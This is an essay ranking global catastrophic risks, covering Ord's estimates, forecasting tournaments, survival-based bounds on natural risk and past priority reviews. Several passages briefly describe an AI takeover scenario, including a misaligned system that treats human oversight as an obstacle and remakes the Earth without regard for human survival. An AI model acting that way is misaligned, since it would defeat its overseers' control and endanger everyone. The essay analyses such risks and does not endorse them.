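# Should a careful review of catastrophic risks change how we rank AI, pandemics, nuclear war, great-power war and climate change?

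## What is being ranked, and what is the usual starting order?

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of a disaster big enough to kill a large part or all of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh recounts in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that, over the last half-century, scientists have learned how asteroid impacts and vast eruptions contributed to earlier mass extinctions, and many have come to worry that human activity could cause something comparable. Most of the discussion is about five threats: artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, nuclear war, war between great powers, and climate change. People who compare them often start with AI first, engineered pandemics second, then nuclear and great-power war, and climate change last.

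In December 2022 the US Congress ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on catastrophic risks within a year and every ten years after that. Under the U.S. Code (2022), each report must include expert estimates for the next 30 years and, where feasible, separate figures for how likely each threat is and how bad its consequences would be. To inform the government's response, RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, assessed six threats: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, fast and drastic climate change, supervolcanoes, and collisions with asteroids or comets. It did not assess great-power war as a separate threat.

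Donors and people choosing careers face the same choice on a smaller scale. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that picking the right problem could raise a person's impact more than a hundredfold. The figure comes mostly from global health, where costs and results are far easier to measure than for disasters that have never happened.

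### Catastrophe and extinction

The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, which today means more than 800 million deaths. The 1918 influenza doesn't meet that threshold, since it killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and Covid-19 killed a much smaller share. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on one of the forecasting studies, says it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

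Other definitions differ. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a proposed threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, which Covid-19 would exceed. Congress set no numerical threshold and referred to events that significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential. Besides extinction, the term covers a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a lasting dystopia that nobody can undo. (Congress uses "existential risk" more narrowly, for extinction alone.)

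A nuclear war could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. One team of modellers, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, most of them through famine. Other modellers expect less soot and milder effects. Even on the higher estimate, some 3 billion people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly cause extinction. If the survivors rebuilt, the war would be the worst disaster in human history, but humanity would still have a future. A permanent dystopia would be an existential catastrophe even if it began without mass death, so a casualty count alone would not identify it.

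### The five threats

The AI scenario that gets the most attention is loss of control, in which developers build a system more capable than people, fail to align its goals with human ones, and cannot stop it. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes less direct routes to catastrophe, where people use AI to wage more destructive wars, or AI advances dangerous branches of science faster than anyone can govern them.

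An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that people have deliberately altered. It could start with a laboratory accident, a state weapons programme or a small group that wants to kill many people. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, but someone designing a weapon can try to make a pathogen more lethal.

A large nuclear war would kill many people at once through blast and fire, but more could die in a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and harvests fail. States held roughly 12,500 warheads in 2023, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian.

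Great-power war means war between any of the world's most powerful countries or blocs, as in the two world wars. It could turn nuclear. Even if it did not, it could wreck the cooperation needed to deal with other dangers and push states to build new weapons.

Climate change is already under way. The most likely outcome is 2–3°C of warming, which would bring more floods, fires, droughts and famines and hurt the poorest people most. Fears of a global catastrophe centre on less likely cases, in which emissions are higher or the climate responds more strongly than scientists expect, and on the strain warming puts on societies that also face other dangers.

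### Ord's 2020 estimates

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, gave a numerical version of the usual order in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the probability that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. Aird (2020) transcribed the figures into a public database of such estimates.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
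| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
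| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| All natural risks (without pandemics) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | about 17% |

Ord gives nuclear war and climate change the same risk, so his numbers don't support the common habit of ranking climate last. AI makes up more than half of the total. The two catch-all categories, "other" and "unforeseen", together outweigh engineered pandemics and come to more than 25 times nuclear war and climate change combined. The "other" category covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) points out that if these five items share a risk of 1 in 50, at least one must be much riskier than nuclear war, though none of them is among the five threats that people usually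 discuss.

Great-power war has no line of its own in the table because Ord treats it as a risk factor, which does harm mainly by making other catastrophes more likely or worse. He guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is well over one percentage point, but the other lines already include it, so adding a separate entry would count it twice.

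Ord has explained how he calculated two of these estimates. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%. Multiplying these gives 10%. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, which gives 0.1%. Quadrupling the chance of full-scale war would raise this to 0.4%, or 1 in 250, still far below his estimate for engineered pandemics.

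Ord presents these estimates as his own subjective judgements. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to separate them from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that a reader of the evidence need not accept them. The total of one in six assumes that humanity will recognise the dangers and respond; if people mostly went on ignoring them, his guess would be about one in three. He rounded most of the figures to the nearest factor of ten. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he judged that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but he gave no new estimates.

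Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the engineered pandemic estimate three times too low, the two would change places. Nuclear war would still rank below engineered pandemics even if its estimate were tripled to 0.3% and theirs were cut to a third, or 1.1%. Aird doubts that a factor of three is wide enough for questions like these, where even the order of magnitude (the nearest factor of ten) may be uncertain. He also finds it unclear what the AI estimate includes. Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual shift of power to machines, and does not state whether the 1 in 10 covers them.

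### Likelihood, expected harm and the value of extra work

A person who puts AI at the top of a list might mean that AI is the threat most likely to cause a catastrophe, that it carries the most expected harm, or that extra work on it would do the most good. The same people can rank the threats differently depending on which of these they are judging.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, included 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report the superforecasters' median answers for the period to 2100. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe and AI a 2.13% chance. They reversed the order for extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, giving AI 0.38% and nuclear weapons 0.074%.

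Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a fifth of humanity on average. Counting only people alive today, the superforecasters' medians then imply about 70 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 60 million from AI. If the average toll were below about 14%, AI would have the higher expected toll. The order by expected harm therefore depends on a severity figure that nobody knows well.

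The ranking depends even more on how much one values future people. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse for someone who counts only the present generation, but far worse for someone who also counts everyone who might have lived later. In a deliberately simple calculation, 80,000 Hours assumes one generation per century, so 100 million years would hold a million generations. If those generations count, the chance of extinction outweighs everything else in the calculation, and AI leads nuclear weapons by five to one on the superforecasters' figures, regardless of how many people a lesser catastrophe would kill.

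Many people reject that weighting. Some hold that nobody is wronged by never coming into existence. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the complaint that attention to hypothetical future lives draws concern away from people suffering catastrophes now, especially marginalised and indigenous peoples. Other critics ask who decides what humanity's "potential" is, since influential accounts of it reflect ideals that most people alive may not share. A reader persuaded by these objections has reason to rank the threats by their risk of global catastrophe instead, and will take nuclear war and climate change more seriously relative to AI than Ord's table suggests.

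The usual framework judges the value of extra work on a problem by three factors. Scale is how much harm the problem could cause. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it, on the reasoning that early contributors take the best opportunities. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much progress extra effort would make. The three are in effect multiplied, so a score near zero on any of them makes extra work worth little. If nothing could be done about AI risk, for example, its scale would be no reason to work on it.

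This is why a funder can rank climate change low without thinking it is mild. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending on climate at roughly $6–10 billion a year as of 2024, and judges that climate receives more than ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. As Aird notes, Ord's figures are relevant only to scale, not to the other two factors.

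The superforecasters seem to have reasoned similarly. When the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share. When asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion as if nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, they gave nuclear risk the most and AI the second most. The most likely explanation is that they thought AI was more underfunded than the other risks.

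### What would count as a substantial change

A swap at the top would be the most visible change a review could make to the order. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics would overtake AI if the ratio between their risks shifted by slightly more than a factor of three, which is about the error he allows on a single estimate.

A tenfold change in one estimate is a larger revision, but it may barely change the threat's rank. If the estimated risk from climate change rose tenfold, to 1 in 100, it would pass nuclear war but stay behind engineered pandemics. Policy might still need to change substantially, since a 1 in 100 risk justifies far more spending than a 1 in 1,000 risk.

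A review might also add a new risk to the list. Ord put the risk from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30, so discovering a serious new hazard would partly confirm his estimate of the total risk, even though it would change the ranking. A new hazard with a risk of 1 in 100 would rank third among the named threats, ahead of nuclear war.

A ranking can also compare each threat's share of the total risk, which can change without any new evidence about that threat. If a reviewer cut Ord's estimate for AI to a tenth and kept his other estimates, AI's share of the summed risk would fall from about 53% to 10%, and the share of engineered pandemics would rise from about 18% to 33%. A foundation that divided a fixed budget by share of risk would then nearly double its spending on pandemics.

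## Why do a few human-made threats stand out from the rest?

Ord puts the combined risk from natural hazards other than pandemics at 1 in 10,000 per century, a thousandth of his figure for AI. Much of the evidence for that gap is how long humanity has already survived.

### The argument from survival

Suppose natural hazards had posed a 10% risk of human extinction in every 10,000-year period. Humanity would have had a 90% chance of surviving one period and an 81% chance of surviving two. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, or thirty periods, so its chance of surviving until now would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. At a 50% risk per period, the chance would have been about one in a billion, and at 1% it would have been 74%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against a very high natural risk, but only weak evidence against a risk of 1% per period.

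The 4% is the chance of surviving if the risk was that high, not the chance that the risk was that high. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe the 10% figure could still believe it.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to set upper limits on the yearly extinction rate, μ. They assume that μ has stayed constant, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then find the rate at which that chance drops to one in ten. For a record of 200,000 years, solving e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1 gives a μ of about 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000 per year. They hold this bound with modest confidence. For near certainty, they use the rate at which the chance of survival drops to one in a million. Because these risks are so small, multiplying the yearly figure by 100 gives roughly the risk per century.

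| Record of survival | Confidence | Highest natural risk per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | Near certain | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | Modest | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | Modest | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | Modest | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

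These limits cover all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has identified yet, but they are only upper limits. A limit of 0.1% per century is no lower than Ord's estimates for nuclear war and climate change, so the 200,000-year record alone can't rule out that nature is as dangerous as either. The record of the genus *Homo* gives a limit ten times lower, but it is a less direct guide because several *Homo* species died out while others survived. Showing that natural hazards are less dangerous than human-made ones therefore also requires direct evidence.

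### Asteroids, eruptions and other species

Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often the main natural hazards occur. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), RAND's report for the US government, estimates that an asteroid about 30 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, hits Earth roughly once a century. Larger events are much rarer.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century | Source |
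|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 300 m across (devastates a country) | 100,000 years | 0.1% | Willis and colleagues |
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 500,000 years | 0.02% | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
| Asteroid about 3 km across (global devastation) | 10 million years | 0.001% | Willis and colleagues |
| Supereruption (more than 1,000 cubic km of material) | 15,000 years | 0.7% | Willis and colleagues |
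| Eruption as large as Toba, 74,000 years ago | 60,000 to 6 million years | 0.002–0.2% | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Flood basalt (vast, long-lasting lava flows) | 20–30 million years | 0.0003–0.0005% | ÓhÉigeartaigh |

For asteroids, the long-run rate overstates the present danger, because astronomers have charted the paths of 95% of those more than 1 km across. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid of that size will hit Earth in the coming century, while the long-run rate implies 1 in 5,000. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes an impact as preventable with enough warning.

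Supereruptions look more worrying at 0.7% per century, seven times Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, but the average one is far from certain to kill everyone. At that rate, our species has already lived through about thirteen in 200,000 years. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after Toba, which threw out about ten times the minimum for a supereruption, and most great apes show no population crash at the time. These findings count against an earlier theory that Toba nearly wiped out humanity. The frequency of supereruptions is also uncertain, since an older estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite puts the interval at 1.1 million years, more than sixty times what the 0.7% rate implies.

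Extinction rates for other species provide a separate check. High estimates for mammals, about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, come to roughly 0.02% per century. The typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, which implies about 0.01% per century. Those rates include slow declines and competition between species, and our own ancestors probably drove some of their relatives extinct. Even so, they agree well with the limit from the genus *Homo*. They also agree with Ord's 1 in 10,000, but he helped calculate the limits, so his figure isn't further support.

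### Can survivors learn anything from their own survival?

Nobody could look back on human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore makes catastrophes that kill all observers look rarer than they are.

Their main example is an eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in each period and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it occurs. Survivors who studied the geological record would find an eruption in only about one period in eleven, because histories with more eruptions mostly have no survivors. The true rate would be 5.5 times the observed rate.

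Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. People in that example have a 55% chance of surviving each period, so their chance of surviving thirty is about one in 60 million. Their survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are less frequent than the example assumes. Thomas shows that this effect cancels the bias that arises because only survivors can observe the record, so over a long record the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one.

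Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. The Martian would exist whether or not humanity had died out, so no selection effect could mislead her, and she would take 200,000 years of human survival as evidence of low risk. Humans have the same facts about eruptions and extinctions, and Thomas sees no reason for them to conclude otherwise merely because they could not have observed a history in which humanity died out.

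Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had taken the objection more seriously and tested how much it could raise their limits. They supposed that a species must pass some further step, such as acquiring language, before it can study its own past. If that step comes by chance, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because, if extinction rates were high, only species that took the step unusually early would survive to study their past, and they would see a short record.

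The limits fail only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of around 200,000 years. In that case, every observer would see a long record, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing doesn't look fixed.

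Thomas thinks that even this concession is a mistake. The correction starts from the fact that humans became observers and counts only what their long record adds. But humans had to survive to become observers, so the fact that they did is also evidence about the extinction rate. When Thomas includes it, the likelihood of every extinction rate changes by the same factor, and the original limits return, even in the fixed-time case. He expects disagreement about one premise, that ordinary reasoning about chances can ignore how many people would exist under each outcome. A reader who rejects it can still use the fossil record of other mammals, which humans could have studied whatever those species' extinction rate.

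### Where the survival record stops helping

The limits hold only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so humanity's survival before then is no evidence about them. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, illustrates the difference with a rule that estimates the yearly chance of an event as 1/(3n) after n years without one. For 200,000 years, the rule gives about 0.02% per century. For the 77 years between 1945 and Baum's paper, it gives 0.4% per year, or about 35% per century. The 35% figure is a poor estimate of the chance that nuclear war will end humanity, but it shows that a short record can rule out very little.

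If a natural process has long done the same thing as a new technology without causing a catastrophe, that is evidence that the technology is safe. Some physicists worried that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, but cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the formation times of planets to avoid the selection problem and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. AI systems and pathogens designed to be as lethal as possible have no natural counterpart, so this kind of evidence isn't available for them.

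The absence of a limit doesn't make a threat likely, so the claim that human-made risks are larger needs its own evidence. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026), which models past nuclear close calls, estimates that a civilisation keeping its weapons on high alert faces a yearly risk of 0.1% to 1%. Even the lower figure is about fourteen times the near-certain upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction. The comparison is loose because the model concerns the survival of a technological civilisation, not the species, and a few decades of history constrain its estimate only weakly.

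Baum's larger complaint is that the world has changed in ways that alter the harm natural hazards can do. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so most of the human past is no guide to whether it would collapse. Geomagnetic storms did almost no harm before the industrial revolution but can now disrupt power grids, and a small asteroid exploding in the air could be mistaken for a nuclear attack. A disease that once wiped out an isolated group and left no trace could now spread around the world by air.

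Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can amplify a natural risk. But they point out that for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year, modern life would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, using their most cautious upper limit on that risk, or 870, using their tightest. Most of the resulting danger would then be human-made.

Baum's criticism is stronger for catastrophes short of extinction, but it probably doesn't put eruptions or asteroids among the leading threats. Even if every supereruption would now kill more than a tenth of humanity, the risk would be 0.7% per century, well below the 4% that the tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons through 2100. Natural pandemics are harder to dismiss because the hazard itself depends on how people live and travel.

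### What makes a threat grave

Most bad events never come close to killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg explain this in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* by describing three layers of defence. People try to prevent disasters, they respond to those that begin, and some are likely to survive even a global catastrophe. Extinction requires all three layers to fail. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would fail one time in a thousand.

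Six features help a threat get past these defences or make its risk hard to limit:

- Worldwide reach matters because unaffected regions can send help and rebuild.
- A threat that reaches isolated survivors defeats the last defence. People live on remote islands, and some have several years of stored food.
- Something that copies itself or adapts can start small and keep growing while people try to stop it.
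- Speed leaves less time to respond.
- Weak prospects of recovery can make a catastrophe permanent even if many people live through it.
- Without a track record, nobody can use past survival to cap the risk.

The table below gives rough scores, and "high" always means worse. "AI" here covers only loss of control, and "great-power war" covers only wars that stay non-nuclear.

| Threat | Worldwide reach | Reaches isolated survivors | Copies itself or adapts | Speed | Hard to recover from | No track record |
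|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | High | High (disputed) | High | High (disputed) | High (disputed) | High |
| Engineered pandemics | High | Medium (disputed) | High | High | Medium (disputed) | High |
| Nuclear war | High (disputed) | Low (disputed) | Low | High | Medium (disputed) | Medium |
| Great-power war | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Climate change | High | Low (disputed) | Medium (disputed) | Low | Medium (disputed) | Medium |

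AI and engineered pandemics rank highest, as they did in the starting order. But the scores only cover how bad a threat could become once it started, and leave out how likely it is to start. A planet-destroying accelerator accident would score high on reach, speed and permanence, even though its probability is tiny. The last column also reflects how little we know about a threat more than how dangerous it is.

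The scores for AI are the least certain. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and remakes the Earth's environment without regard for human survival, which would leave no island as a refuge. But he also reports that many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely, and in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* a RAND scientist argues that killing everyone would not be easy. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling for assessing the risk's likelihood or consequences.

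The danger from an engineered pathogen depends largely on whether remote places would close their borders in time. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews a scenario in which an agent with a long incubation period and no early symptoms could infect most of humanity before anyone noticed. He cites an assessment, co-written by Snyder-Beattie, that rates the likelihood of outright extinction from an engineered agent as "extremely low". Ord is far more pessimistic, putting the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 30.

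Willis and colleagues think that the ecological damage from a nuclear war could lead to extinction, whereas ÓhÉigeartaigh considers direct extinction unlikely. Research on refuges favours ÓhÉigeartaigh's view. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of which places could best withstand various catastrophes. No place was resilient to all of them, but Australia and New Zealand came up repeatedly as refuges from nuclear winter because they grow a lot of food and would cool less than the Northern Hemisphere. However, Australia's alliance with the United States might make it a target, and New Zealand has a small industrial base and would struggle without imported fuel and medicine.

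Scholars disagree about the most extreme risks from climate change. Ord judges the direct risk of extinction very low, while others reply that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases, in which feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost add to the warming. The damage would also be long-lasting. Baum cites projections that greenhouse gas emissions will delay the next ice age by at least 30,000 years.

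The dispute over recovery may matter most for the ranking. Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think survivors of a collapse would very probably rebuild, but Baum and his co-authors are less optimistic in a more detailed analysis. Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at 0.1%, assuming that only 2% of full-scale wars would end humanity's potential. If the true share were 20%, his estimate would rise to 1%, a little under a third of his figure for engineered pandemics.

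## Have earlier reviews changed their authors' rankings?

Several organisations have worked through long lists of dangers and published their conclusions, which provide some evidence of whether close study changes the ranking. In five such reviews, published between 1987 and 2025, no reviewer who began with a clear first choice gave it up. Most of the changes were lower in the ranking or happened because the reviewers redrew the list.

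### When experts and budgets disagree

The oldest of the five reviews, *Unfinished Business* (1987), was the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) first attempt to compare the problems it faced. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior staff compared 31 problems, mainly pollution, including indoor radon, pesticides, hazardous waste and global warming. Most of the problems could never cause a global catastrophe, but the review is still useful here because specialists had to compare dangers outside their own fields.

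The Environmental Protection Agency had no agreed ranking of risks to start from, although its budget implied one. Morgenstern (1987), who headed the agency's policy analysis office at the time, describes how the agency's review worked in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. Four groups worked for about nine months, each on one kind of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and damage to "welfare", such as corroded materials and poor visibility. Each group produced its own ranking, and nobody tried to combine the four.

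The staff had to rely on judgement more than they had expected. They had fairly good data on about 30 toxic air pollutants, which posed a moderately high health risk, but little or none on hundreds or thousands of others. The 30 might have been a small part of the problem, or the worst of it if the agency had chosen to study the most dangerous chemicals first.

No problem ranked high or low for all four kinds of harm. Global warming, for example, ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for both kinds of health risk. The rankings also differed from the agency's priorities, which were closer to national opinion polls.

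| Problem | Risk, as the staff ranked it | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Worker exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Pesticides | Relatively high | Low | Medium |
| Accidental chemical releases | Relatively high | Low | High |
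| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

Accidental releases don't fit the pattern, since the public worried about them and the agency did little. Morgenstern warns against reading the table as a list of mistakes. The staff ranked only the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already working hard on it, as with industrial water pollution. They also ignored the cost of reducing each risk. Morgenstern still suspected that money should move towards the neglected problems, because the first steps against a problem usually achieve the most per dollar.

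In 1989 the head of the EPA asked its Science Advisory Board to check the findings. In the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board valued the attempt to compare the risks more than the accuracy of the rankings. Its members doubted that anyone had enough data to rank health risks accurately. They also objected that the staff had defined the 31 problems to fit existing laws and programmes, and so had mostly missed the wider loss of habitats and species. The board put habitat loss and species loss in its own top group of ecological risks, alongside climate change and ozone depletion.

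The EPA's budget was slower to change. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, wrote in *Environmental Protection* (1991) that funding still followed public opinion more closely than scientific assessments. The GAO took this from the board's report, so it isn't a separate measurement. The budget was slow to change partly because about a dozen environmental laws left the EPA little freedom to move money between problems. People who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection later used the EPA study to support their case.

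The staff's ranking differed greatly from the order implied by the budget, but Congress had largely set that order one law at a time, and nobody had based it on a comparison of risks. A review would probably change an order that somebody has already reasoned through, like Ord's, by less.

### Ranking by the value of extra work

In 2014 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, set out to choose which catastrophic risks to fund work on. Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* listed the leading candidates in the order he would pick them. Biosecurity, which covers both natural and engineered pandemics, came first. Research on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) and how to govern it came second. AI was a doubtful third.

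Berger's colleagues had briefly investigated climate change, nuclear weapons, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and geomagnetic storms, and had studied geoengineering and biosecurity in more depth. They judged each one by its scale, tractability and neglectedness, though they used slightly different names for these criteria.

Natural hazards dropped out partly because humanity has survived them for so long and partly because large impacts and eruptions are rare. Antibiotic resistance dropped out because humanity had managed without antibiotics until about 1940. Most climate work did poorly because American donors already spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it, whereas Berger could find only about $10 million a year being spent on geoengineering research worldwide.

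Berger thought nuclear weapons could do as much extreme harm as anything in his top three, but he set them aside because donors were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. Climate change was the only other catastrophic risk he knew of that received even $10 million a year from philanthropists.

He predicted that, after enough study, most of the remaining risks would look less worth working on than at least one of his three. He said he had low confidence in the list. On AI, he was inclined to defer to researchers in the field, most of whom seemed unworried about powerful autonomous systems. His colleague Holden Karnofsky disagreed in a note on the same page, saying he thought the stakes were high enough to justify work on AI even if the work had only a small chance of helping.

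By early 2015 AI had moved up the ranking. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation to wait for a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. After the conference, an open letter showed that a wide range of experts thought AI carried real risks and that research could help prepare for them. This new evidence was mostly about what experts believed, much less about how an AI catastrophe might happen. But Berger's doubts had rested on expert opinion, so it was a fair reason to change his mind. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research, which was a reason to rank AI lower because it left less for another donor to do.

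Biosecurity stayed first. Open Philanthropy called it the most threatening risk on its list, with the possible exception of AI. The next group contained geoengineering, AI, geomagnetic storms (pending a study of conflicting claims about them) and projects that would help against several risks at once. Staff had also looked into nuclear weapons and atomically precise manufacturing (a proposed technology for building things atom by atom) in the meantime, but neither was in that group. Berger's prediction mostly held, but this was a weak test because the same team applied the same criteria only months later.

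80,000 Hours also ranks problems by how much good extra people could do, and it has put AI first since 2016. In 2025 it announced a large revision in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. The main addition, near the top, was AI-enabled power grabs, in which a government or a small group uses AI to seize extraordinary power and perhaps keep it permanently. This was partly a narrower and more urgent version of "stable totalitarianism", which the list had previously included as an emerging challenge. 80,000 Hours thought power grabs might be even more important for people to consider than AI takeover, because so few people work on them.

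The same revision merged nuclear weapons into great-power conflict, on the grounds that nuclear risks account for much of the worry about such a war. It listed no change in the ranking of pandemics.

Splitting or merging entries can reorder a list without any new evidence about the dangers. If Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI were divided equally among takeover, power grabs and other misuse, each would be 3.3%, level with engineered pandemics. Merging entries can move a threat up the list. Ord's estimate for nuclear war alone is 0.1%, level with climate change, but he attributes about a tenth of all existential risk to great-power war. A combined entry for the two kinds of war would be roughly 1.7%, third among the five threats. The EPA's advisers had made much the same complaint about the list of 31 problems.

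### What four years did to Ord's estimates

In February 2024 Ord reviewed how four of the threats in his table had changed since he finished the book. He found that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For both pandemics and AI, he found some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it.

He lowered the climate risk for two reasons. Emissions now looked likely to follow a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, on which many of the most severe predictions depend. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The likely range, which had been 1.5–4.5°C for four decades, was now 2.5–4°C.

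Ord points out that these are different kinds of change. People reduced the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which put his 2020 estimate out of date. The work on climate sensitivity showed that the danger had been smaller all along, so the estimate was already too high when he made it.

Ord raised his assessment of nuclear risk almost entirely because of events. Russia had invaded Ukraine, bringing nuclear powers closer to war than he had expected. The last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026, and he thought stockpiles would probably start growing again. Larger stockpiles could affect the risk of extinction as well as the chance of war, because Ord had kept his original estimate low partly because nobody knew of a way for existing arsenals to kill everyone.

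For pandemics, he weighed health agencies' poor performance during Covid-19 and the weak spending on biodefence afterwards against the arrival of several vaccines within a year. AI might help attackers design pathogens, but better genetic sequencing and cleaner indoor air could help defenders.

On AI, Ord took some comfort from the shift from game-playing agents to language models, which are not agents by nature and learn a great deal about human values from human writing. He also thought that these models might level off near human ability because they learn from human text. Both points are now much weaker, because developers run language models as agents on long tasks, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Ord counted the race between technology companies as a bad sign and governments' new interest as a good one.

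He didn't change his rounded figures because none of the risks had changed much. But when figures are rounded to the nearest factor of ten, 1 in 1,000 covers everything from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 320, so a risk could double without changing the published number.

Ord had originally given nuclear war and climate change the same estimate, so even small changes could affect their order. He now thinks the risk from nuclear war is higher and the risk from climate change is lower, which puts nuclear war above climate change. His revised view therefore supports the common practice of ranking climate change last among the five, which his original figures did not. He found no clear reason to change the order of AI and engineered pandemics.

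### The case against comparing by probability

Willis and colleagues, who wrote RAND's 2024 assessment, had no initial ranking to defend. Congress had chosen the six hazards. They searched the unclassified literature on each and asked the same questions about all six: what causes the risk, what the consequences could be, whether the danger is growing, and what people could do about it.

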